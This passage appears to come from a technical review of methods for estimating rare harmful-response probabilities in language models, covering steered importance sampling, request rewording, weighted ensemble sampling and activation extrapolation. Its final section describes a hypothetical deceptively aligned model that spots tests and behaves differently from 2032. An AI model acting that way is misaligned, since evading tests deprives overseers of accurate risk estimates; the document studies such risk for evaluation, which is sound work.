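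The last column is very sensitive to judge errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, 63 percent of requests would show at least one hit even for a model that never misbehaved. For Olmo-3-7B, even if every hit were a false alarm, the judge's error rate would be only about one in 50,000, assuming the rate is the same for all requests. So unless the judge errs much more often on other models' responses, most of the 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B comes from responses that are actually harmful.

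### A less safe version of the same model

Brute force on this scale took more than three million responses per model. To avoid generating that many, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, with a less safe version of the same model as the proposal. They create it by steering, which here means changing the model's activations by an adjustable amount to make refusals less likely. The weight is again p(y)/q(y), where y is now a harmful response and p and q are its probabilities under the original model and the proposal.

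Suppose the original model begins a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts, the steered model does so half the time, and both models write in exactly the same way after the opening. Every harmful response then has a weight of 0.0002. With 1,000 samples from the steered model, a tester expects 500 harmful responses and a relative error of about 3 percent. With 1,000 samples from the original model, the tester would have less than a 10 percent chance of seeing any.

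Real steering is less tidy, because it makes some harmful responses much more likely and others only slightly more so. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. For N samples, the squared relative error of the estimate is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where r is the share of the proposal's responses that are hits, and D is the variance of the hits' weights divided by the square of their mean. In the example, r is 0.5 and D is zero. Stronger steering raises r, which shrinks the first term, but it also moves the proposal further from the original model and tends to raise D.

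D grows with the length of the response because the weight is a product with one factor per token:

p(y)/q(y) = ∏ p(yₜ | earlier tokens) / q(yₜ | earlier tokens)

Suppose steering, as a side effect, shifts a series of harmless two-way word choices from 50:50 to 60:40. Each choice multiplies the number of samples needed by 0.5²/0.6 + 0.5²/0.4, or about 1.04. This means 10 choices multiply it by 1.5, 100 choices by 59, and 500 choices by about 700 million. With 500 choices, a typical response has a weight about 24,000 times smaller than the average, so most tests would greatly underestimate the probability.

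Angell and colleagues limit this growth in two ways. The first is to switch from the steered model to the original model after a set number of tokens. All later factors are then exactly 1, so if the steered model makes only the first ten of those word choices, the multiplier stays at 1.5 however long the response is. But the original model may then go back to refusing, which lowers r.

They can also mix the two models' probabilities at every token. An equal mixture turns the 60:40 choices into 55:45 choices, and the multiplier for a hundred of them falls from 59 to 2.7. Mixing also ensures that the proposal can produce every response the original model can, as importance sampling requires. But it protects only weakly against bad luck in long responses, because an equal mixture limits each factor to 2, and the product of a hundred factors can still reach 2¹⁰⁰.

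Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to choose the three remaining settings, which are the strength of the steering, the point of the handover and the share of the original model in the mixture. They draw a pool of responses under many random settings and use the judge to identify the harmful ones. They then score each candidate setting by how probable it makes these harmful responses, giving more weight to those that the original model is more likely to write. The highest-scoring setting gives the proposal that is closest, among the candidates, to the ideal one, which is the original model restricted to harmful responses. Scoring another candidate requires no new responses, only one pass through the model for each response in the pool.

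Yang and colleagues tuned the settings on a tenth of the requests and used the same proposal for every request. For every model, the tuned proposal had a lower squared error than the alternatives with other steering strengths. But they point out that tuning needs a pool that already contains harmful responses. If even the steered models almost never produce the behavior, the pool will have too few examples for tuning.

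### How far brute force can check the estimates

Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 importance samples with brute-force estimates from 10,000 responses to the same request. The two estimates were close for most requests. They report that importance sampling matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 brute-force samples would have only about a 5 percent chance of including even one response with the behavior.

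The brute-force estimates are imprecise at low probabilities. An estimate of 10⁻³ means ten hits in 10,000 responses, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 × 10⁻³ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. The comparison also excludes requests for which brute force found no hits, which distorts the results for the rarest behavior. If a request's true elicitation probability is 10⁻⁵, brute force finds no hits about nine times in ten, and the request is excluded. In the remaining cases, the brute-force estimate is at least 10⁻⁴, ten times too high, so a correct importance sampling estimate would look like a serious underestimate.

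The check provides little evidence about estimates below 10⁻⁴, and some published estimates are far lower. Angell and colleagues estimate a probability of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. At that rate, naive sampling would need about 600 billion responses for a 95 percent chance of producing at least one harmful response. The estimate shows that the harmful responses sampled from the proposal are extremely unlikely under the original model, but the proposal may have missed more likely ones.

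Yang and colleagues tested their method, iterative unalignment, on much rarer events whose probabilities had been estimated independently, though the models were smaller and the targets artificial. The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Google's Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. The suite has more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. Iterative unalignment also uses an altered copy of the model as the proposal, but it retrains the copy's parameters instead of steering its activations. Training rewards the copy for moving toward the event and penalizes it for moving too far from the original model's token probabilities. The penalty rises when the importance weights become too uneven.

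The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, with training included, for events that depend on the presence of particular tokens and have probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. On GPT-2 Small, 128 samples from the trained proposal gave estimates of events rarer than 10⁻⁷ that were usually within a factor of about 16 of the reference value. (This factor is the 95th-percentile error over repeated runs, averaged across events.) That is a large error, but 128 naive samples would almost certainly contain no instance of an event this rare.

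The training can use a surrogate instead of examples of the event. A surrogate is a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters and tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is a software agent gaining permissions it should not have and then deleting important data, the surrogate might be the probability of a delete command. This would also reward harmless deletions, but that only wastes samples. A surrogate that ignores some of the ways the event can happen is worse, because the proposal may make those ways even rarer and give them enormous weights. Yang and colleagues warn that this problem can exist even when the weights in a batch of samples are nearly equal.

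### Rewording the request

A reliable estimate for one query may be far off for a slightly different query. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each. (It refused the other four, which concerned biosecurity.) The rewordings often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, even though they were not attempts to break the models. The request with an estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 had a rewording with an estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻³. For another request, rewording raised the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28.

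Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, but Angell and colleagues also checked it with naive sampling. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 responses to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11 to 61 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4, and from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

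These are the worst of 25 rewordings, so they do not show that rewording raises the risk on average. Angell and colleagues describe the rewordings as generally equivalent in meaning, but one of their printed examples leaves out a stated wish to hurt someone, and a model might answer that milder version more readily. Still, a developer who tests only one wording of each dangerous request could easily misjudge the risk users will face by a factor of a thousand.

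Angell and colleagues also used the 7,725 rewordings to test how well they could predict the chance that at least one of n new queries has an elicitation probability above some threshold. They put a random 30 percent of the rewordings in an evaluation set and treated the other 70 percent as queries that arrive after release. If F is the share of evaluation queries at or below the threshold, the predicted chance is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 2 of 2,000 evaluation queries are above the threshold, F is 0.999, and the predicted chance that at least one of 500 new queries exceeds it is 39 percent. The predictions matched the held-out 70 percent well at several thresholds.

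This was an easy test because the queries were split by rewording, not by request. Each request had 25 rewordings, so the chance that none of them landed in the evaluation set was 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500. Nearly every "unseen" query was therefore a rewording of a request already in the evaluation set. The result shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether it can do so for requests on new subjects. The simple formula also predicts that no query will be riskier than the worst one in the evaluation set. Predicting beyond that point requires extreme value theory, which Jones and colleagues use for their forecasts.

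### Rewriting whole responses

Dorman and colleagues use a method that physicists call transition path sampling, which needs no proposal model. They cut a complete response at a random point and let the original model write a new ending. If the new response scores higher on the property of interest, they keep it. If it scores lower, they keep it with a probability that shrinks as the drop in score grows. At a bias strength of 1, they keep a response that scores two points lower 14 percent of the time. Repeating this thousands of times gives a random walk through responses that favors high scores.

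The original model writes every new ending, so its token probabilities cancel out of the rule for keeping a response. Dorman and colleagues run the walk at a series of increasing bias strengths and combine the results with ordinary samples. They use the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a statistical method from chemistry, to work out how strongly each walk favored high scores and correct for it.

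They tested transition path sampling on TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. One of the rare events was a story that scored as very hard to read on a formula based on word and sentence length. Compared with 4.2 million ordinary samples, which used about the same number of tokens, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower, with much narrower error ranges for rare scores. In many of the stories with extreme scores, the model had got stuck repeating one syllable inside a single huge word.

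Dorman and colleagues had no known answer to compare with beyond the range of the ordinary samples, so they checked whether the estimates there were stable. Doubling the length of the walks sometimes changed the estimates for the rarest responses by nearly 100%. They conclude that these estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude. The walks also tended to get stuck at high bias strengths. Changing an early token discards almost everything after it, including whatever made the score high, so the walk nearly always rejects such changes.

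Like the searches over queries, the walk needs more guidance than a judge's yes or no. Dorman and colleagues recommend a smoother substitute, such as a count of suspicious words. Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events and found no hits for those with known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

### Moving effort to promising beginnings

Another approach is to intervene while responses are only partly written. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) develops a general version of this for language models. Sequential Monte Carlo extends a population of partial responses a little at a time, copying the promising ones and dropping others. A learned "twist" function scores how promising each one is and also influences which tokens come next. When the goal is to sample only responses that show the target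 behavior, the method also estimates the probability of that behavior.

The ideal twist function would give the exact probability that a partial response goes on to produce the behavior. For an empty response, this is the elicitation probability, so a tester with the ideal function would not need to sample. In practice, researchers train an approximation. Yang and colleagues note that when the behavior is scored only as present or absent, this training needs examples of the behavior, which may be as hard to find as the rare event.

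Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, dispense with the training. Their method comes from simulations of how proteins bind, and it resembles splitting, except that it works on partial responses to one query. It proceeds as follows:

1. Start N empty responses, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend all of them to the next checkpoint.
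3. Sort the partial responses into groups that seem similarly likely to lead to the behavior.
4. Within each group, choose responses at random in proportion to their weights and copy them, so that every group ends up with about the same number. Share the group's total weight equally among its copies.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of those that show the behavior.

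Suppose that at some checkpoint 99 of 100 partial responses are refusals and one has begun to comply, each with a weight of 0.01. After step 4, there are 50 refusals with a weight of 0.0198 each and 50 copies of the compliant beginning with a weight of 0.0002 each. The copies continue independently. If only one copy ends in a harmful response, the estimate is 0.0002, whereas the smallest nonzero estimate from 100 naive samples is 0.01.

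The original model writes every token, so there are no per-token factors to multiply, and the estimate is correct on average however the groups are chosen, though poor groups make it less precise. Liu and colleagues found that a harmfulness score doesn't group partial responses well early on, when there is little text to score. Their preferred version first groups them by the model's activations and switches to the score at a later checkpoint. The method still can't copy a compliant beginning unless at least one of the N responses produces it by chance.

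### Three methods on the same requests

Liu and colleagues compared weighted ensemble sampling with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with the steered proposal of Angell and colleagues, giving each method the same number of samples. In the first test, they estimated the probability that a model with 33 million parameters would write a toxic continuation of a children's story. For one opening, they obtained a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ by naive sampling of about a million responses. They then made 40 separate estimates with each method, using 14,336 samples per estimate.

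The average of the 40 estimates was within 5 percent of the reference for three versions of weighted ensemble sampling that used activations, 10 percent off for twisted sequential Monte Carlo, and 35 percent off for the steered proposal. These differences are weak evidence about which methods are more accurate. The reference is based on only 13 hits, so it has a relative error of about 28 percent. The individual estimates also varied so much that chance alone would put the average of 40 off by 25 to 55 percent, depending on the method.

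The spread of the estimates is a better basis for comparison. Their standard deviation was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the best version of weighted ensemble sampling, 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the steered proposal and 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. For naive sampling with the same budget, it would be 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. By this measure, weighted ensemble sampling was about twice as efficient as naive sampling, and the other two methods were less efficient. However, a few very high estimates can strongly affect a standard deviation. Naive sampling would return zero 84 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for weighted ensemble sampling and about 11 to 13 percent for the other two methods.

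The second test used StrongREJECT requests and Llama-3.1-8B. The brute-force figures come from 10,000 responses, and the others are averages of five estimates, each made from 1,024 samples.

| Category of request | Brute force | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Steered proposal | Weighted ensemble, score only | Weighted ensemble, activations then score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 1.79% | 1.77% | 2.23% |
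| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 2.13% | 2.06% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0 | 0.57% | 0.40% | 0.31% |

Weighted ensemble sampling with activations came closest in every row. But the first two behaviors are not rare, and 1,024 naive samples would have estimated them at least as precisely. The method clearly improved on naive sampling only for illegal goods, where it needed about a fifth as many samples.

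The test results are also weak evidence of how a well-tuned steered proposal would compare. A proposal is supposed to make the behavior more common, but in this setup only 2.3 percent of the steered proposal's responses were harmful for disinformation and 1.9 percent for hate and harassment, both lower than the original model's rates.

Liu and colleagues make a stronger case for their method when the definition of harm changes after the test. They collected samples to estimate the probability of stories above a strict toxicity threshold, then reused them for a looser threshold, where the true probability was nearly seven times as high. The two rival methods had been within 8 percent of the reference at the strict threshold, but their reused samples gave estimates about 60 percent too low. The versions of weighted ensemble sampling that used activations were off by 1 or 2 percent. A proposal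 built to produce one kind of response seldom produces the other kinds that a broader definition includes. A developer who expects to revise the rules for its judge therefore has reason to keep sampling from the original model.

### What access each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Guidance for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Steered proposal | Activations and token probabilities | Examples for steering, and harmful responses for tuning |
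| Iterative unalignment | Parameters and gradients | A smooth surrogate for the behavior |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Token probabilities | A trained twist function |
| Transition path sampling | Ability to continue a partial response | A graded score for complete responses |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | Ability to continue a partial response, and activations for the best version | A graded score for partial responses, or activations |

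People outside the company that runs a commercial model could use only the last two methods, and only if the company lets users supply the beginning of the model's response. Not every provider allows this. The company itself has the access needed for all five methods.

Length is a harder problem for developers. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that answer directly. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning first or act over many steps. The formula for the weight still holds for these models, but it can have thousands of factors. Handing over early keeps most of them at 1, but this only helps if a few altered tokens at the start can still influence what the model does thousands of tokens later.

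## Extrapolating from the model's activations

Activation extrapolation, unlike the methods described so far, does not require the target behavior to appear in the samples. A researcher runs the model on ordinary inputs, records its activations and fits a probability distribution to them. The estimate is the probability, under this distribution, of activations that would produce the behavior, even if none of the recorded activations came near them.

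The researcher therefore has to know which activations would produce the behavior. This is easy on Wu and Hilton's test bed, where the behavior is outputting one particular token. A transformer multiplies its last vector of activations by a fixed matrix to get the logits, so a researcher with the matrix can check which token a vector would produce, even if no input has ever produced that vector.

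### A bell curve for a single number

Wu and Hilton included Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) as a simple baseline. It reduces each input to one number, the target token's logit minus the highest logit. This gap is negative when the model outputs some other token and zero when it outputs the target. GLD assumes that the gaps follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. It estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ from samples, then calculates the probability that a value drawn from that distribution is at least zero.

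Suppose the gap has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2. Zero is then five standard deviations above the mean, and the normal distribution gives a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for a gap above zero. A few thousand samples are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation well, while naive sampling would need millions to produce the target token once.

The method's weakness is that it assumes the curve's shape. The Student-t distribution is also bell-shaped, but it gives more probability to extreme values. How much more depends on a setting called its degrees of freedom. With ten degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation, it gives a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 400 times higher. Even if this curve were correct, about nine in ten tests with 1,000 samples would contain no hit.

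In their experiments, Wu and Hilton replaced the normal probability with a more flexible formula:

exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c

The researchers fitted the constants a, b, c and ε to the known probabilities of other tokens. The formula keeps the general shape of the normal tail, but the fitted constants determine how quickly the probability falls as the gap widens. Without known probabilities, a developer could not fit the formula.

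### Four billion activations from 65,536

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the whole activation vector, which has 512 numbers in these models. It makes no assumption that the activations are normal. Instead, it cuts each recorded vector into two parts and recombines the parts from different inputs:

1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and record the last activation vector v for each.
2. Whiten the vectors by calculating u = A⁻¹(v − μ), where μ is now the mean vector and A is a matrix for which AAᵀ equals the covariance matrix. Every coordinate of u has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two coordinates are correlated.
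3. Choose a direction d in the whitened space.
4. Split each u into a part a that lies along d and a remainder b.
5. Add the a of every input to the b of every input, which makes n² synthetic vectors, and calculate the fraction that would make the model output the target token.

With 65,536 inputs, step 5 produces about 4.3 billion synthetic vectors, as many as the inputs in the brute-force run that supplied the reference probabilities. For any given b, the values of a that produce the target token form a single interval, so the computer can sort the a values once and look up how many fall inside, instead of checking every vector. The same recorded activations work for every target token, whereas importance sampling needs new samples for each.

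For example, suppose a and b are independent numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the behavior occurs when their sum is at least 6. The probability of this is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. In 1,000 samples, the expected number of occurrences is about 0.01, so a tester will almost certainly see none. But combining every a with every b from those samples gives a million pairs, of which about 11 should have a sum of at least 6.

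These 11 hits give a less precise estimate than 11 independent hits would, because a single unusually large value of a can produce many of them. The count has a standard deviation of about 16, and about one test in six has no hits. The estimate is therefore accurate only to within an order of magnitude, but naive sampling would need about 45,000 samples to match its relative error.

The gain also depends on how evenly a and b contribute to the behavior. If a alone determines the outcome, recombining doesn't change the estimate, because each a is just counted n times. Wu and Hilton calculate how many samples QLD needs to reliably get a nonzero estimate when both parts are normally distributed. For a behavior with probability 10⁻⁹, their formulas give roughly 32,000 samples if the parts contribute equally, 100,000 if one contributes twice as much as the other, and a billion if only one matters.

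Splitting the influence evenly between a and b is hard because a has one dimension and b has 511. For most choices of d, b would have nearly all the influence. Wu and Hilton therefore look for the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target token, and use its direction as d. If the activations were normally distributed, this would be the most likely of the vectors that produce the token.

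### Uncorrelated parts can still be linked

Recombining is valid only if a and b are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the other. Whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, meaning that there is no linear trend between them. Uncorrelated variables are independent if they are jointly normal, but otherwise they can be strongly dependent.

Suppose a is again normal, but b always has the same size as a, and a coin flip determines whether it has the same sign. The correlation is zero, because the cases with the same sign cancel those with opposite signs. But the sum is 2a half the time, so it reaches 6 when the signs match and a is at least 3, which has a probability of 6.7 × 10⁻⁴. QLD would still estimate about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 61 times too low, because a and b each have the same distribution as before and recombining them discards the link between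 them.

QLD can also overestimate a probability. Let b equal a when a is between −1.54 and 1.54, and −a otherwise. The two are again uncorrelated, and each is still normal, but their sum can never exceed 3.08. QLD would assign a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to an impossible event.

Treating a and b as independent is an example of the presumption of independence, the principle that, when a full calculation is too hard, one can make an estimate by assuming quantities are unrelated until someone identifies a relation between them. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025), an undergraduate thesis that expands on the work with Hilton, illustrates the principle by estimating the number of valid Sudoku grids. A grid must satisfy 27 rules, one for each row, column and three-by-three box. Treating all 27 as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 grids. Accounting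 exactly for the box rules and treating only the 18 row and column rules as independent gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹. The second estimate is better because it includes more of the puzzle's structure, but it is still 17 orders of magnitude too low because of the relations it leaves out.

Wu and Hilton found direct evidence that this assumption limits QLD. When they gave the method many more than 65,536 samples, its accuracy improved at first and then levelled off, still below that of the importance sampling methods. More samples would eventually eliminate errors from an uneven split, but not the error from treating linked parts as independent.

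Wu also describes attempts to estimate the probability without samples by calculating how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. One method, covariance propagation, assumes that the activations are normally distributed at every layer and calculates how each layer changes their means and covariances. It performed poorly because the real activations were far from normal. QLD avoids that assumption by using recorded activations, but it models only the last step of the network, not how the earlier layers produced those activations.

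### The ranking of the four methods

Wu and Hilton gave all four methods roughly the same number of model calls and scored them with the Itakura–Saito loss, after a correction fitted to known probabilities. These are the average losses over the eight input distributions, where lower is better:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
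| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD on every model, and QLD beat GLD. On the four-layer model, the typical error was about a factor of 9 for QLD and 12 for GLD, compared with 14 for the best constant guess and 5 for MHIS. GLD was therefore only slightly better than the best constant guess, even with four constants fitted to the right answers.

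The ranking was less consistent for individual input distributions. On the four-layer model, QLD did better than MHIS on random Spanish tokens (a loss of 1.77 against 2.19), but worse than GLD on the word lists, the hexadecimal characters and the capitalized word pieces. QLD also did worse as the models grew. On hexadecimal characters, its loss rose from 2.00 with one layer to 2.43 with four, where it was hardly better than a constant guess.

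These figures probably understate QLD's performance slightly. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a bug in the published code's search for the shortest vector and report that fixing it improves QLD's results.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also propose Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which applies splitting to activation vectors without recombining parts. Activation vectors are easier than sentences to change in small random steps. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, so the model outputs the target when the score reaches zero.

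GA-AMLS starts with 2,000 whitened vectors drawn from recorded activations. At each level it keeps the 40 percent with the highest scores, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy through a 900-step random walk in which its score never falls below the current cutoff. A probability of 10⁻⁷ takes about 18 levels, since 0.4¹⁸ is roughly 10⁻⁷. That is about 32 million proposed moves, but each one requires rerunning only the model's last step, not the full model.

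The walk must also favor activations that are common on ordinary inputs, or it would drift toward vectors that score well but almost never occur. Webb and colleagues could use the input distribution for this. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of a model's activations, so GA-AMLS uses a substitute, called the prior. Under the prior, the 512 whitened coordinates are independent, and each follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The method's name refers to the gradient of this prior, which nudges each step toward more typical activations.

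If the walks are long enough, GA-AMLS gives a correct estimate on average, but of the probability under the prior. Whether this matches the probability under the input distribution depends on how well the prior describes activations more extreme than any in the recorded sample. Parulekar and Liu tested this by changing the degrees of freedom for 12 target tokens on each of three input distributions. These are the results for hexadecimal characters on the two-layer model:

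| Prior | Share of tokens with estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Normal | 92% |

The choice made little difference on the other two distributions. With only 12 tokens, 8 percent is a single token, so the table does not show that three degrees of freedom is better than five. The shape of the assumed tail can still determine the estimate, since a developer who chose a normal prior would have underestimated 11 of the 12 probabilities by a factor of at least 1,000.

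The prior also presumes independence, this time between coordinates. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this, but argue that the assumption is at least explicit in GA-AMLS and easy to replace. They tried a version of the Student-t prior in which coordinates tend to be extreme together, and the one severe underestimate disappeared.

Both GA-AMLS and QLD can also count activation vectors that no text would produce. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, so most points in activation space correspond to none of them. Fitting the prior to real activations keeps the walk near plausible vectors, but neither method checks whether any input produces a given extreme vector.

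### What a wrong estimate costs

Parulekar and Liu wanted to score each method's raw estimates, without Wu and Hilton's correction. Because the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, they designed the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. For a true probability P and an estimate E, it is

P^(α − 2 − γ) × ∫ (t − P)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from P to E.

The integral adds up a penalty over the probabilities between the truth and the estimate, and the penalty is larger near zero. The small constant ε keeps the total finite when E is zero. The setting α determines how steeply the penalty rises near zero, and so how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate by the same factor. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are about equal, and higher values penalize underestimates more. With α = 2 and both ε and γ at zero, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. A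 positive γ gives extra weight to the rarest behaviors.

For a behavior with a probability of 10⁻⁷ and γ = 0, the values of ε that Parulekar and Liu used give these losses:

| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16 | 94 |
| Zero | about 330 | about 300,000 |

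The choice of α can change which method looks better. Suppose one method's estimates are always ten times too high, while another's are exact for half of all behaviors and ten times too low for the rest. At α = 1.5, the first method's average loss is 3.0 and the second's is 1.5, so the second looks better. At α = 2, the averages are 1.4 and 3.3, so the first looks better.

### The ranking reverses

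Something similar happened when Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates on the same three models and eight input distributions. The table gives average losses with γ = 0:

| Setting | Model | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | One layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| α = 1.5 | Two layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| α = 1.5 | Four layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| α = 2 | One layer | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
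| α = 2 | Two layers | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| α = 2 | Four layers | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

When the loss function penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, GA-AMLS has the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and almost the same loss as QLD on the two-layer model. When it penalizes underestimates more, QLD has a much lower loss than the other methods on all three models. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which helps it avoid the heaviest penalties. GA-AMLS is less biased, but its errors vary more from token to token, and some of its estimates are far too low.

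The importance sampling methods ranked first in Wu and Hilton's evaluation but rank last here, mainly because the two evaluations treat estimates of zero differently. Wu and Hilton's correction replaced each zero with a small positive number, whereas the SPB loss penalizes it in full. The size of the penalty depends on ε, and the losses of MHIS and ITGIS fall steeply as ε increases. The order of GA-AMLS and QLD hardly changed as Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

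A zero is also less misleading in practice than its score suggests. A developer who gets a zero from importance sampling can see that the search found nothing, but an estimate from GA-AMLS that is 1,000 times too low looks like any other estimate. Repeating the calculation does not reveal the error. When Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 targets, the five estimates for a target usually agreed closely, even though the errors varied by orders of magnitude between targets.

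All of these raw estimates are poor by ordinary standards. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS has an average loss of about 28 on the four-layer model, the same as if all its estimates were 250 times too high. QLD's average loss of 47 is the same as if all its estimates were 650 times too high. The typical error is probably smaller, because a minority of very bad estimates can dominate these averages. For example, at α = 2, the hexadecimal input distribution alone accounts for more than 98 percent of QLD's average loss on the four-layer model.

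At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS has its largest advantage over QLD on the rarest tokens. It had a lower loss than QLD on all three models for tokens that appeared fewer than 2,000 times in the brute-force run (probabilities below about 5 × 10⁻⁷). For more common tokens, its loss was only slightly lower on the one-layer model, and QLD did better on the two larger models. When Parulekar and Liu excluded the tokens with the least reliable reference values, GA-AMLS no longer consistently had a lower average loss than QLD at α = 1.5, most clearly on the two-layer model.

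Parulekar and Liu recommend setting α to 1.5 for comparing methods impartially, around 2 for overseeing a product, and between 3 and 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm. A developer auditing for catastrophe might prefer QLD because it errs on the high side in these small models, but it may not do so in others. Its bias depends on how the models' activations happen to depart from independence, and assuming independence can also produce estimates that are far too low, as the example with the coin flip showed. Multiplying every estimate by a fixed safety factor would be a more transparent form of caution, although the factor would have to be 1,000 or more to make up for the worst estimates from GA-AMLS.

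GA-AMLS is also slow, taking 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target token and three to seven times as long as the importance sampling methods. That is practical for a few behaviors but not for a survey of thousands.

### What long responses would require

Both evaluations used models with at most four layers, inputs made of independently drawn tokens, and single-token outputs at temperature zero. Applying activation extrapolation to a commercial model would mean changing nearly every part of this setup.

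For a single token, the last activation vector determines the output, and a known matrix defines exactly which vectors produce the behavior. A response of 500 tokens involves 500 such vectors, each of which depends on the tokens before it, so no fixed region of the first vector's space contains exactly the cases in which a harmful response will follow. A developer could train a classifier to predict harmful responses from early activations, but this would normally require examples of those responses, and the method is supposed to work without them.

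A judge model could reduce the problem to estimating the probability of a single token again. In Wu and Hilton's example of buggy code, a researcher could record the judge's activations just before its final YES or NO and extrapolate to the region that produces YES. The random draws used to sample the response would become part of the input. But the estimate would include the judge's mistakes, which could far outnumber the real cases of a behavior that occurs once in a billion.

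The fitted distribution would also have to describe more varied inputs. Real queries fall into groups, such as programming questions, medical questions and requests for stories, and their activations may too. Whitening uses one mean and one covariance matrix for all of them, and QLD would combine part of an activation from a programming question with the remainder from a medical one. Fitting a separate distribution to each group, as in a mixture of normal distributions, might help. Wu suggests such mixtures as an improvement on covariance propagation. But a group that is rare in the sample would have too few activations to fit, and that group could be the one that produces the behavior.

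Larger models also have longer activation vectors. A covariance matrix for 512 dimensions has about 131,000 distinct entries, while one for 8,192 dimensions has about 34 million. A set of 65,536 samples would provide 128 per dimension in the first case and only eight in the second, so whitening would be much less precise. QLD would also have to find one direction that matters as much as the other 8,191 combined.

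Finally, a developer would need a way to check the prior. On the small models, Parulekar and Liu chose its shape using tokens common enough to measure by naive sampling, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. A developer could do the same with fairly common behaviors in a large model. But the prior they chose this way still underestimated the probability of one of the 12 rarer tokens in the hexadecimal experiment by a factor of at least 1,000. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with tests on real inputs, and say that the estimates cannot certify a model as safe.

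## Can a probability be estimated without finding an example?

Wu and Hilton got their best estimates from importance sampling, but the organization behind their work, the Alignment Research Center, still puts most of its effort into methods that use a model's internals. The reason, according to its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), is that importance sampling and splitting can estimate a behavior's probability only after finding inputs that produce it, and a capable model might misbehave only on inputs that testers cannot produce.

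### A model that waits for 2032

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk about ARC's research, gives the example of a model that works out the current year from each input. Its outputs are exactly what the developers want before 2032, and from 2032 on it does something completely different. A developer who suspects this could test the model on newspaper articles with changed dates. But an article set in 2032 also has to name the right president and get many other details right, and a capable model might recognize a test from one mistake. The developer can't fix the mistakes, because nobody yet knows what will happen by 2032. Such a model is deceptively aligned, and it could pass every test its developers can run.

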